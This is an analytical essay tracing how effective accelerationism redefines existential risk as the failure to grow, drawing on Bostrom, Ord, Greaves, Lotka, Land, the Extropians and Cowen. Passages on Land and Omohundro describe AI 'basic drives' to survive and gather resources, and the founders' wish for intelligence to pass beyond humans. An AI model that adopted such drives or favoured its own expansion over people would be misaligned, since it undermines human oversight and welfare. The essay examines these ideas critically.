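# How effective accelerationism redefines existential risk as the failure of civilization to grow

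## How existential risk was defined before 2022

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a pro-technology movement that began online in 2022. Its members want faster technological and economic growth, and above all faster development of artificial intelligence. Its founding texts go beyond favouring growth and tie what is good to the spread of intelligence and to the amount of energy a civilization captures and uses. By that measure, a world that stops growing has lost almost everything of value even if nobody dies, and a government that succeeds in slowing AI down may do more harm than the AI would have done.

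Effective accelerationism (e/acc) adapted its view of existential risk from philosophers it argues with. By 2022, they had been using the term for twenty years and had never limited it to extinction. From the start, it also covered a world that survives but permanently stagnates. The philosophers had left the meaning of "value" open, and e/acc's founders turned to physics to define it.

### Bostrom's definition and its four classes

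In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely. A stolen car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called risks that are both global and terminal existential. Terminal outcomes include more than death, and one of his examples for an individual is a lifetime in prison. He defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

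The word "permanently" excludes many temporary disasters. Bostrom classed as endurable a conventional world war, a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade, and even a stifling global "dark age", so long as it passes. He added that endurable does not mean acceptable. By the same reasoning, a ten-year halt to AI research would not be an existential catastrophe unless it became permanent or led to something permanent.

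In 2002 Nick Bostrom sorted existential risks into four classes: bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), he reworded the definition, so that an existential risk is one that could either wipe out intelligent life from Earth before its time or cause the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential to develop in desirable ways. He also introduced new classes based on technological maturity, which is roughly the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. The new classes match the old ones only approximately.

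| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Intelligent life from Earth dies out before it reaches technological maturity | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humans live on, but civilization collapses for good, keeps collapsing, or levels off short of maturity | Crunch |
| Flawed realization | Civilization reaches maturity in a bad form that nobody can repair | Shriek |
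| Subsequent ruination | Civilization reaches maturity in good shape and later throws its prospects away | Whimper |

Permanent stagnation is the class of existential risk that matters most for e/acc, and Bostrom's 2002 account of it reads in places like an accelerationist's. He imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world, and a world government that uses surveillance or mind control to make itself immune to revolt and permanently halts technological development. He thought other stable social arrangements could do the same, and noted that many regions still struggle to build institutions that support high growth. Civilization might also use up its easily accessible coal, oil and ores, collapse, and find it too hard to recover, or the technology needed to advance further might prove too hard to develop.

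He judged a crunch much less probable than a bang and advised readers not to let crunches play a dominant role in their thinking. He put the probability of existential disaster of any kind at 25% or more, and he counted a badly programmed superintelligence among the bangs. He added that crunches would deserve a closer look if technological and economic development slowed substantially. He grouped gradual loss of human fertility, which accelerationists would later treat as a leading danger, with supernovae as too unlikely to cause a global terminal disaster.

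In one of the whimpers, Bostrom described a race to colonize space in which selection favours whichever replicators spend all their resources on sending out more probes. Such a civilization would expand as fast as possible, but he counted it as a catastrophe because the things worth having would be lost along the way. His scheme therefore allowed growth itself to be the disaster, which a reader who holds that growth is the good cannot accept.

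### Who, what and for how long

The definition has three parts: whose future is at stake, what makes that future valuable, and how lasting the loss has to be. One can change any of them separately, and most later disputes amount to changing one or more of them.

Bostrom defined existential risk in terms of Earth-originating intelligent life rather than humanity because he saw no reason to think that "the biological species concept tracks what we have reason to value". If people evolved or modified themselves until they no longer counted as *Homo sapiens*, that need not be a catastrophe. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a Convergence Analysis blog post that collects these passages, points out that if humans died out, value would continue if another intelligent species later evolved on Earth or if aliens did well elsewhere. An existential catastrophe might therefore, in theory,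 not be overwhelmingly bad, though the post holds that this changes little in practice.

Bostrom noticed that whether delay is an existential risk can depend on whose future is considered. If a good future has to include as many as possible of the people now alive, then even a perfectly smooth passage to an advanced civilization eighty years from now is a major existential risk, because nearly all of those people will have died before it comes, barring some breakthrough in life extension or the wide use of cryonics. He called that "if" a loaded one and declined to settle it. This may be the best argument for haste in the early literature, but it rests entirely on the claims of people now alive, and e/acc's founders based their argument on something else.

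### Ord and Greaves

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of humanity, so he and Bostrom agree on who is included. Ord lists three ways to lose that potential: extinction, unrecoverable collapse, and unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is stuck in a terrible form with little or no value. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog, he gave the examples of a ruined environment that reduces people forever to foraging and a "world in chains" under a global totalitarian regime.

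A pleasant plateau has no obvious box in Ord's scheme. Bostrom lists it by name. In Ord's it counts only if one thinks that people who live well and never advance have lost nearly all they could have been, and he leaves that judgement to a long collective discussion which he hopes humanity will hold once it is safe. He does address haste directly. Each year the expansion of the universe carries galaxies beyond our reach, which might seem to call for a desperate rush, but Ord puts the yearly loss at about one part in five billion. At that rate a century's delay costs one part in fifty million. (Bostrom had worked through a similar trade-off in 2003, in a paper called "Astronomical Waste".)

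Neither man had said exactly what "potential" is. Hilary Greaves (2023) examined the possible meanings one at a time in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. Her paper came out a year after e/acc began, but she analyses the older literature.

Greaves starts with human extinction as the definition and finds it inadequate. Everything dies eventually, if only because the universe runs down, so the extinction must at least be premature. The end of the species is also no loss if successors carry on whatever made humans matter. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Bostrom's wording does not mention sentience, the capacity to feel, but it matters if the successors might be machines. Greaves does not treat it as an absolute requirement. If a machine that feels nothing replaced us and then created great numbers of beings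 with good lives, she would not necessarily call that a catastrophe.

Extinction alone is still too narrow, because it omits the locked-down dictatorship and the permanent collapse. So she turns to loss of value. Counting value with hindsight produces odd results: if you help a stranger across the road, and through a chain of accidents a tyrant is born a century later, your kindness was an existential catastrophe. She therefore prefers *expected* value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probability on the evidence. An event C is an existential catastrophe when

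E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)]

Here V is the value of the future, X is immediate, painless human extinction, and α is some large fraction. She thinks 90% or 50% would do. "Given" refers to the change that C would cause, not to what C would be evidence for. Otherwise, if a dictatorship had secretly made itself permanent, the public's discovery of this would count as a separate catastrophe.

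An example with invented numbers illustrates why Greaves prefers expected value to a literal reading of "potential". Suppose extinction is worth 0 and the future as we now expect it is worth 100. A world dictatorship then takes over, with a 99% chance of lasting to the end, which would be worth 5, and a 1% chance of falling, which would restore the 100. The best future still open is worth 100, as before, so potential in the literal sense has not dropped, but expected value has dropped to about 6. Greaves concludes that "potential", properly understood, is expected value, and that it is clearer to say so. Her own definition adds that the loss must be permanent.

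Whether a pleasant plateau passes the formula's threshold depends on V, which the formula does not specify. A plateau may keep most of the value if V counts good lives on Earth over the next billion years, but it keeps almost none if V counts settled star systems or energy use. Greaves notes that even the badness of extinction depends on contested views about whether it is good to add happy people to the world and how much suffering weighs against happiness.

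She also points out that, on a natural reading of "event", never settling space is not an event, so it might not be a catastrophe even if settling space would be enormously good, though something that made settlement far less likely could still be one. A slow loss of momentum fits the definition poorly for the same reason. She also discusses an opposite concept proposed by Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt, the "existential eucatastrophe", an event that hugely raises the expected value of the future. Her possible examples include the industrial revolution in the past and friendly advanced AI in the future. Accelerationists could express much of their view with this concept, without redefining risk.

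Bostrom's and Ord's older definitions are both still in use. The August 2025 paper *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses Ord's, while *Extinction of the human species*, a review in the journal *Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, uses Bostrom's.

### The complaint that the definition carries its values inside it

In *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) object to this whole family of definitions. Their chapter grew out of a paper they circulated in late 2021, a few months before e/acc appeared. They call the dominant school the "techno-utopian approach" and trace it to three commitments: transhumanism, the view that there is value in becoming something more than human; total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize the sum of well-being, including by adding people; and strong longtermism, the view that effects on the far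 future should sometimes decide what we do now. Without these commitments, they argue, it is hard to see why failing to reach technological maturity should be a catastrophe.

Cremer and Kemp's best example compares two futures. In one, nuclear war soon kills everybody. In the other, people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Both are existential catastrophes under Bostrom's definition. Cremer and Kemp say this treats the two as morally equivalent, but that claim goes too far, since one existential catastrophe can be much worse than another. Still, a definition that puts them in the same class needs defending, and they are right that it would probably surprise most people.

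Cremer and Kemp offer some evidence that the underlying views are rare. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the broader family that includes utilitarianism. In a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, 90% of the 760 respondents were men, and the median age was in the early thirties. As Cremer and Kemp concede, who holds the views has no bearing on whether the views are true. Their logical point about Ord seems to me stronger for a reader who cares about definitions. Ord wants humanity to make itself safe first and work out its potential afterwards, but nobody can tell which risks threaten our potential without some idea of what it is.

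They also ask why a long future without industry should be abhorrent to someone who prizes virtue, freedom or equality. Before modern medicine and industry, something like half of all children died before adulthood, which is a reason for anyone, transhumanist or not, to object to such a future. That justifies reaching and keeping roughly the living standards that rich countries have now. It gives no reason to regard levelling off there as a disaster, which is the point on which e/acc and its critics disagree.

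Cremer and Kemp foresaw that division. They write that a transhumanist sees slower technological progress as a risk, while others see the risk in speeding it up. They propose studying the causes of global catastrophe and human extinction empirically, and debating separately, as ethical questions, how bad extinction would be and which kinds of society are worth having. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies also criticizes Bostrom, but from the opposite side, calling his concept "rather un-transhumanist in spirit" because he treats risk as a threat.

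### Entropy and free energy

E/acc's founders describe growth in the language of thermodynamics, the physics of heat and work, and two of its quantities come up constantly.

Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements fit what we can see of a system. Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with about 24 litres of air at room temperature on the left and nothing on the right. When the partition is removed, the air fills the box. Each molecule now has twice as much room, so the number of possible arrangements doubles once for each of the roughly 6 × 10²³ molecules. The air will not gather on the left again because almost none of these arrangements have all the molecules there. This tendency of entropy to rise in an isolated system is the second law of thermodynamics.

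Free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system at a steady temperature,

F = E − TS

where E is the energy, T the temperature above absolute zero and S the entropy. In the box, E has hardly changed, because the air pushed against nothing as it spread. S has gone up by about 5.8 joules per kelvin. At 300 kelvin, F has therefore fallen by about 1,700 joules. Had the air pushed slowly against a piston, it could have done that much work. Now it cannot, although no energy has gone missing. (Neuroscientists use "variational free energy" for a different, statistical quantity.)

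Living things and cities do not break the second law of thermodynamics, because they are not isolated. They take in free energy as food, fuel or sunlight, use it to build and repair themselves, and give off heat, which raises the entropy around them by more than they lower their own. The Earth also gives off more entropy than it receives. It radiates about as much energy as it gets from the Sun, but emits roughly twenty low-energy infrared photons for each photon of sunlight, and that difference powers nearly all life.

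### The Kardashev scale

The Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed his scale in 1964, while thinking about what radio signals other civilizations might be able to send. He ranked them by the power they use: a Type I civilization uses about as much as humanity did then, Type II the output of a star, Type III the output of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later turned the three steps into a continuous scale:

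K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

P is power in watts. Type I is 10¹⁶ watts and Type II is 10²⁶, and each step of 0.1 on the scale is a tenfold increase in power.

Humanity uses about 20 trillion watts, or 2 × 10¹³. The base-10 logarithm of that is 13.3, and subtracting 6 and dividing by 10 gives a K of 0.73. Statisticians disagree by about a trillion watts over how to count wind, solar and hydroelectric power, but 19 or 21 trillion watts also gives a K that rounds to 0.73. Sagan's Type I is 500 times current use, which humanity would reach in a little over three centuries if energy use grew by 2% a year. Type II is five trillion times current use.

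Writers use "Type I" for at least three different levels, and the gap between them is large.

| Meaning of Type I | Power in watts | K on Sagan's formula | Compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kardashev's figure for Earth in 1964 | 4 × 10¹² | 0.66 | Humanity uses five times as much |
| Sagan's round number | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 | 500 times today's use |
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.12 | 8,500 times today's use |

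By Kardashev's own figure, humanity passed Type I decades ago. The choice between his figure and Sagan's matters less for Type II, because the Sun's full output of 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts gives a K of 2.06, close to Sagan's value of 2.

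## Earlier arguments that growth is an end in itself

People who praise growth may mean that it is good for people, that it is good in itself, or that it is inevitable. These are separate claims. If machines took over the economy, the last humans died out, and the machines went on doubling their output every few years, someone who wants growth for what it does for people would call this a disaster. Someone who thinks growth is good in itself would have to call it a success. Someone who only thinks growth is inevitable has made a prediction, which doesn't commit them to either judgment.

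E/acc's founders make all three claims, sometimes in one sentence. Most of what they say has precedents, with the closest in the work of the biophysicist Alfred Lotka, the philosopher Nick Land, the Extropians (a group of technology enthusiasts in the 1980s and 1990s) and the economist Tyler Cowen. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, one of the movement's founding texts, cites only Land of these four. It also cites the physicist Jeremy England, for his hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, and the geneticist Ronald Fisher. The founders may not have read Lotka, the Extropians or Cowen, despite the similarities.

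### Lotka on the energy that organisms capture

Lotka made his argument in a 1922 paper, *Contribution to the Energetics of Evolution*. He started from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's remark that living things compete above all for available energy, which is much the same as free energy. Organisms that are better at capturing this energy and using it to help their species survive should therefore spread. At first they may only take energy from their rivals. But if a source of energy is still unused, a species that can tap it adds to the total flow of energy through the living world, and natural selection preserves that species too.

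Matter works the same way, and where it is scarce, organisms can still increase the flow by cycling it faster. Lotka's example was American farming, which then produced about 1.37 × 10¹⁴ kilocalories of food a year, enough for some 105 million people. If crops grew twice as fast and farmers harvested twice a year, the fields could feed twice as many people without holding more plant matter at any one time.

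Alfred Lotka concluded that natural selection tends to maximize the flow of energy through living things, "so far as compatible with the constraints to which the system is subject". He thought humans had probably been obeying this law without knowing it, by enlarging and speeding up the cycle of matter.

Lotka held, with conditions, that growth in energy use is close to inevitable. He warned that it was "not lawful to infer immediately" that evolution as a whole maximizes energy flow, because selection can only act on organisms that happen to arise, though he expected suitable ones to appear sooner or later. The growth also lasts only while there is unused energy and matter. Where energy is limited, the advantage goes to the organisms that use it most economically. He also admitted that he had yet to establish what it meant for the flow to be the maximum "compatible with the constraints".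 This is a large gap, because with enough constraints any flow is the maximum.

In the modern commentary *Maximum Power as a Physical Principle of Evolution*, the physicist Luís Bettencourt writes that Lotka's idea must be true because it follows from the laws of physics. That seems too strong. Physics implies that organisms need available energy, but whether selection then raises the total energy they use depends, as Lotka himself said, on which organisms arise and how much energy is still unclaimed.

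Lotka did not say that a larger flow of energy was better than a smaller one, so anyone who treats a larger flow as a goal needs a separate reason to value it. E/acc's founders supply one when they speak of following the "will of the universe".

Effective accelerationists also claim that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and converts it to more entropy. Lotka was more guarded. He found the biologist James Johnstone's view that life slows the rise of entropy "perhaps not wholly convincing", but allowed that animals might still evolve towards wasting less. *What did Lotka really say?*, a critical reassessment of his papers, finds that his principle becomes one of maximum entropy production only under rather strict extra conditions.

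The founders' programme fits Lotka's theory well in one respect. They want civilization to leave the solar system because "most free energy lies outwards", and Lotka's condition holds as long as unclaimed energy remains there.

### Land on capitalism without a human purpose

Nick Land taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s. In his 1993 essay "Machinic Desire", quoted in Matthew d'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*, he called the history of capitalism "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". Causes do not run backwards, so the phrase makes more sense as a claim that markets and machines together already behave like an artificial intelligence that is building itself out of human resources.

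Land (2017), in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, explains the mechanism as feedback. A thermostat uses negative feedback to return a room to its set temperature. Capitalism runs on positive feedback, in which commerce and industry stimulate each other and nothing counteracts them. In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, the philosopher Vincent Lê supplies the step that Land leaves out. Competition forces firms to put most of their profits into better means of production instead of enjoying them, and the better equipment brings more profits, so what began as a means becomes the end. Land writes of this process: "It grows in order to grow. Mankind is its temporary host, not its master."

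Land calls the process "inherently nihilistic", a strange idea for a pro-growth movement to inherit. He clearly denies that capitalism exists for the good of people, and he thinks it more or less unstoppable. It is harder to tell whether he thinks its growth is good. Something can have no purpose except its own increase without that increase being worth anything, as with a tumour. In the interview, Land agreed with Lê that asking whether one is "for" acceleration misses the point. Yet he had already said that he loved the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari to exactly the extent that they were accelerationists. He treats their 1972 call to "accelerate the process" as the origin of accelerationism.

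Land comes closest to valuing growth in itself when he writes about the goals of AI. Many AI safety researchers accept the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. Malcolm Pollack, in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, quotes a blog post in which Land rejects it. Whatever its final goal, a mind has reasons to survive, gather resources and become smarter, which the researcher Steve Omohundro called the "basic AI drives". Land regards these drives as the only genuine final goals, and he expects a mind that pursues intelligence for its own sake to outcompete one that is tied to somebody else's purposes.

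Even if he is right about who would win, that would not show that the winner's goals are good, and a defender of the orthogonality thesis can accept his claim without giving up the thesis. His argument also depends on the race continuing, but a world government, or a single AI with control of the world, could stop it and choose some other future. Bostrom's race among space-colonizing replicators is a contest of this kind.

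The founders kept the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. In a footnote they remark that Land "also" emphasized it, which acknowledges him without quite crediting him as their source. They use his vocabulary and look forward to a "technocapital singularity", where technocapital means technology and markets seen as one self-improving system. They dropped his nihilism. Land described capital as using civilization, but they describe capitalism as finding energy and using it to maintain and grow civilization.

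Ali Breland's *Merchants of Death* traces effective accelerationism to Nick Land's writings and notes that its current proponents distance themselves from him and his far-right views. However, their ally Marc Andreessen, an investor, lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, according to The Spectator's *In conversation with Nick Land, the 'father of accelerationism'*.

If nothing can stop the process, it is unclear why anyone should campaign for it. Land accepts this, and writes that colder accelerationists tend to laugh at people who say that something must be done. E/acc's founders want a movement, so they argue that people can still slow growth down. They cite Fisher's theorem that average fitness in a population rises in proportion to the variation in fitness, and infer that regulation slows a civilization's adaptation by making companies and technologies more alike. The theorem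 applies here only by analogy, because it concerns variation that offspring inherit, and much of the variation among companies is not inherited. The founders' argument also weakens the claim that growth is inevitable. If regulators can hold growth back, then growth may be likely across the universe as a whole, but any particular civilization can miss out on it.

### The Extropians and "boundless expansion"

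The Extropians held many of e/acc's positions thirty years earlier. Their leader, the British-born philosopher Max More, says in *Principles of Extropy* (2003) that he began drafting their principles in the late 1980s. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians in America who were devoted to fighting entropy and celebrated "boundless growth".

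For years, the first principle on the Extropians' list was "Boundless Expansion". More (1996) explained it in *The Extropian Principles* as the search for more intelligence, wisdom and effectiveness, an unlimited lifespan, the removal of limits on self-realization, and endless expansion into the universe. Extropians sought to increase extropy, "a measure of intelligence, information, energy, vitality, experience, diversity, opportunity, and growth". Because this definition included energy and growth, an Extropian could have called a bigger civilization better without asking who benefited.

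More then ruled out that reading. In version 3.0 of the principles, More (1998) dropped energy and growth from the definition of extropy, which became a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. He also renamed the principle "Boundless Expansion" to "Perpetual Progress" and added the sentence "We do not pursue technological advance for its own sake." On the Extropians' mailing list, More (2000) explained that the old name had sounded to many people like "growth for growth's sake" and had suggested paving over the universe. By 2003 he was describing extropy as only a metaphor for whatever contributes to our flourishing, not as a real force.

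He presented this as clarification, and it may have been. The 1996 text already includes the phrase "the conditions for our flourishing", so he may have always valued growth only for what it did for people. Either way, the Extropians had noticed the idea that growth is good in itself and deliberately kept it out of their principles about a quarter of a century before e/acc embraced it.

The Extropians also rejected the idea that progress is inevitable. More argued that trusting an external force to deliver a better future makes people passive, and he wanted Extropians to rely on their own efforts. E/acc's founders, by contrast, say their philosophy is about "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process". More also did not derive his principles from one ultimate value. He called them "more like attractors than axioms", whereas e/acc's founders start with thermodynamics and try to derive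 the rest of their philosophy from it.

The Extropians and e/acc still have much in common. Both want to spread into space, and both distrust central planning on the grounds that no panel of experts can know what prices and competition reveal. (More later proposed a "proactionary principle" as a rival to the precautionary principle.) Neither insists on biological bodies. But when the Extropians discussed uploading, they meant moving a person's own personality into a better body, for that person's benefit. The founders of e/acc want intelligence to pass to non-biological substrates, whether or not any particular person goes with it. They call an exclusive focus on transhumanism "awfully anthropocentric".

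The Extropians fought entropy, while e/acc's founders welcome producing it. They disagree less than it appears, because a civilization could resist entropy within itself while producing it in its surroundings, as living things do.

No citation ties e/acc to More, but a company name hints at a link. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist behind e/acc's leading pseudonymous account, founded a computing company called Extropic, a word More had defined in 2003. The field that e/acc attacks has similar roots. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (2024), by SJ Beard and Emile Torres, traces its first wave to transhumanism, as Cremer and Kemp do.

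### Cowen on compound growth

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks that growth is good for people but makes neither of the other two claims. His argument in *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) begins with compounding. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 7 times as large after a century, and one that grows by 3% is about 19 times as large. Cowen gives the example that if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, it would have been no richer in 1990 than Mexico was.

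He then argues that well-being should not count for less merely because it comes later. If it counts equally, a lasting increase in the growth rate will eventually outweigh almost any one-off benefit a government could provide today. Faster growth also eases the ethical problem of weighing one person's gain against another's loss, because after long enough nearly everyone on the faster path is better off than nearly everyone on the slower one.

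Cowen limits this in ways that matter for the comparison with e/acc. He wants to maximize "Wealth Plus", which adds leisure, unpaid work in the home and the state of the environment to ordinary measures of output. The growth has to be sustainable, so a boom that makes collapse more likely does not qualify. He also treats human rights as nearly absolute, so a government may not violate them to raise the growth rate. He does not think growth is automatic either. His 2011 book *The Great Stagnation* described how slowly American living standards had risen since the 1970s.

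The argument is weakest on how long growth can compound. Suppose, for illustration, that growth means energy use and has to stop at Sagan's Type I. A world growing at 3% a year gets there in about 210 years, roughly a century before one growing at 2%, but once the slower world arrives the two are the same size. Faster growth still matters a great deal to the people who live during that century, but the gap does not widen forever. How much that matters depends on how near the ceiling is, and Wealth Plus might keep rising after energy use levels off.

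E/acc's founders share Cowen's belief that small delays cause large losses, but they do not cite him, and they leave out both his commitment to rights and his view that the benefits go to people. Their measure, the Kardashev scale, also differs from his, Wealth Plus, in ordinary cases. If a country shortened its working week and cleaned up its air while using no more energy and producing as much as before, its Wealth Plus would rise but its place on the Kardashev scale would not change.

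## The founding texts of effective accelerationism in 2022

E/acc's founders set out their theory in three newsletter posts. The first came out in May 2022 under four Twitter (now X) pseudonyms. Two of the four, Beff Jezos and Bayeslord, followed it in July with "Notes on e/acc principles and tenets", which contains most of the argument. The remaining post, "What the F* is e/acc?", lists four goals for civilization.

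"Beff Jezos" plays on the name of Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon. It is the pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Forbes identified him in December 2023, after its reporters compared recordings of his talks with Jezos's voice in Twitter's live audio discussions. Bayeslord was still anonymous then.

### Who wrote the posts and why

The movement grew out of those audio discussions. Verdon said in 2026, on the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold, that a few regulars wrote some notes after one long session, and that these became the first post. Jezos and Bayeslord credit that post to a colleague called Swarthy. Verdon then wrote the longer Notes with Bayeslord during a two-week holiday, which he expected to be his last for a decade because he was about to found his company, Extropic. They describe the Notes as "quickly put together",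 and the text is a list of bullet points, so its argument may have gaps.

According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, Jezos announced e/acc on Twitter as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Several users asked what it was, and the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called its promoters "absolutely bonkers". Jezos later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", a deliberately silly or provocative message.

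Verdon gave his fullest early account of his motives in December 2023, in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*. His employer's secrecy had made him guard what he said, and he came to feel that it was also narrowing what he thought. An anonymous account freed him from that and let people judge his ideas without knowing his job or record. Around the end of 2021, he also saw social media algorithms amplifying pessimism about the future, especially about technology. He felt some responsibility to start "a movement of viral optimism about the future".

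In 2026 Verdon said on Manifold that Twitter rewarded both furious agreement and furious disagreement, and so pushed opinion on every subject towards two extremes. The prevailing opinion on AI in the San Francisco Bay Area came from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that treats AI as a grave risk. Verdon took up the opposite extreme to create a rival camp, wherever his own views fell between the two, and he played Jezos as an "instrumental character". His tweets are therefore poor evidence of what he believes. The Notes are better evidence because they make a case and contain hardly any jokes.

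Others who use the label don't have to accept the Notes either. E/acc has no formal organization, and Verdon calls it a "very thin cultural framework" that people may copy and alter as programmers do with shared code. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, favours defensive and decentralizing technologies in his variant, d/acc. The New Atlantis reports that effective accelerationists split about evenly between left and right in an informal Twitter poll. Many of them probably accept the conclusion that technology should move faster without having any view on thermodynamics.

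### The argument of the Notes, step by step

The Notes move from physics to politics in more than thirty bullet points. Their main argument, put in order, has eight claims.

| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matter out of equilibrium rearranges itself to draw energy from its surroundings, and uses that energy to preserve and copy its own arrangement. | Physics |
| 2 | Futures in which matter captures more free energy, and turns it into more entropy, are exponentially likelier than others. | Physics |
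| 3 | Life is matter of this kind, and evolution is a special case of the rule: more copies use up free energy faster, so physics favours whatever copies itself well. | Biology |
| 4 | Intelligence is the same adaptation on a shorter timescale. An intelligent organism spots patterns that lead it to resources. | Biology |
| 5 | Companies and states compete and adapt too. Capitalism directs resources to those that are useful to civilization, so it is itself a form of intelligence. | Economics |
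| 6 | Free and varied markets find and use new resources better than central control does. | Economics |
| 7 | The universe therefore favours larger and smarter civilizations that capture more free energy. | Physics, extended to societies |
| 8 | We should speed this process up and not slow it down. | Ethics |

Steps 1 and 2 start from dissipative adaptation, England's hypothesis that driven matter tends towards arrangements that absorbed and dissipated much energy as they formed. The founders go further and say that the universe "exponentially favors" such futures. They derive this from what they call the "Jarzynski-Crooks fluctuation dissipation theorem", but the physicist Gavin Crooks's theorem compares a process with the same process run backwards, a much narrower claim. In Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*, Molly White argues that the founders drop such names to win over technologists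 who trust anything that sounds scientific. That may describe the effect on some readers. Verdon does know the field, and Extropic designs computers around thermodynamics, but he and Bayeslord stretch the physics too far.

Verdon explained step 3 by comparing a person with a rock of similar mass. An adult at rest gives off about 100 watts of heat, while a rock at the temperature of its surroundings gives off no net heat, so the universe produces entropy faster with people in it. But natural selection requires only that organisms vary, that offspring inherit the differences, and that some organisms leave more offspring than others, not that they produce more entropy. It often favours economical use of energy, as Lotka noticed. Fish that live in dark caves have repeatedly lost their eyes, probably in part because eyes use a lot of energy. A species can therefore reproduce successfully while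 each member uses less energy, so step 3 does not hold as a general rule.

Step 4 is less contentious, at least as a comparison. A species may take thousands of years to adapt to a new food, while an animal that can learn may do it in an afternoon. The founders then add that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain scale, much as water turns to ice at a certain temperature. They give no argument for this. The claim matters because they want to spread consciousness as well as energy use, and a machine that felt nothing might capture energy just as well. They reply that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. Readers discussed this claim in the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *based beff jezos and the accelerationists* (2023). One thought that consciousness must give an advantage, since evolution would otherwise have reached our abilities without it.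 Another asked for evidence from both sides, but nobody provided any.

Step 5 depends on the idea of a "meta-organism", a whole that emerges from many people acting together, such as a company or a state. If customers like a baker's bread, she earns enough to open a second shop, and no official has to work out that the town needs one. The founders call capitalism a form of intelligence in this sense. They say that resources "typically" go to the meta-organisms that are useful to civilization. But a factory can also attract investors by dumping waste into a river, which saves it money and harms other people. Governments usually deal with such harms, which economists call externalities, through taxes, rules or courts. Step 5 is therefore most convincing where prices already reflect the costs to everyone.

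The founders support step 6 with Fisher's theorem and several complaints about central control. They argue that officials use crude models that extend a trend along a straight line or a simple curve. Society is chaotic, so small errors grow, and information decays on its way up a hierarchy. Even total surveillance would not solve the problem, because officials would still have to reduce what they saw to terms a human can follow. A centralised system also fails when the people running it are corrupt.

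These are strong reasons not to plan a whole economy, but weaker reasons to oppose a particular rule. To ban lead in petrol, governments needed to know that lead harms children, but they did not need a model of society.

The same complaints also threaten the founders' own confidence. If civilization is too chaotic for anyone to steer, it is hard to see how anyone can know that speeding it up will turn out well. An essay in Studio Dirt summarizes the early doctrine as saying that people should build "systems of stewardship" for whatever forms of consciousness emerge, which is itself a kind of steering. The founders' best answer would be statistical, since we can predict that air will fill a box without following every molecule. But that prediction is safe because the box holds an enormous number of molecules, whereas we have only one civilization.

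Steps 1 to 7 contain no claims about what is good. The Notes present step 8 as a "goal of e/acc", not as a conclusion from the earlier steps. Verdon was more direct on the Lex Fridman Podcast, where he said that the process of adaptation that produced us is good and that we should keep it going. He called this the core thesis.

That leaves open why the process is good, and the Notes suggest two different answers. One is that we should defer to the "will of the universe", so growth is right because physics makes it likely. The other is a judgement that life and intelligence are valuable, since the founders also call them a "very special state of matter" and want more energy and room to maintain it. Anyone can make that judgement while rejecting steps 1, 2 and 7, but they would then have to ask whether each new technology protects life or endangers it, which is the question e/acc's opponents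 are asking about AI.

### Four goals, and whether they follow

The goals in "What the F* is e/acc?" are more practical, and the founders describe them as interdependent. They want humanity to:

1. harness more energy, or "climb the Kardashev gradient", which in the short term almost certainly means nuclear fission;
2. increase human flourishing through policies that favour a growing population and a growing economy;
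3. create artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do the whole range of intellectual work that people do;
4. develop transport to other planets and other stars, so that humanity can spread beyond the Earth.

The energy goal follows most directly. If we ought to help matter capture free energy, then we ought to capture more of it, and uranium is a large store that we have barely touched. But Verdon defines the next level, Type I, as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth, about 8,500 times what humanity uses now. A large reactor produces some 3 billion watts of heat, so reaching that level by fission alone would take more than 50 million reactors, and the world has fewer than 500.

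In mathematics, a gradient is the direction in which something rises fastest. Verdon applied the term to individual choices in 2026, when Hsu asked him to advise an imaginary young man who was frightened of AI. He said that each person should work out which of their possible actions would do most to raise civilization on the Kardashev scale, and take it. He applied this to himself when he left a secure career in quantum computing to develop more efficient hardware for AI.

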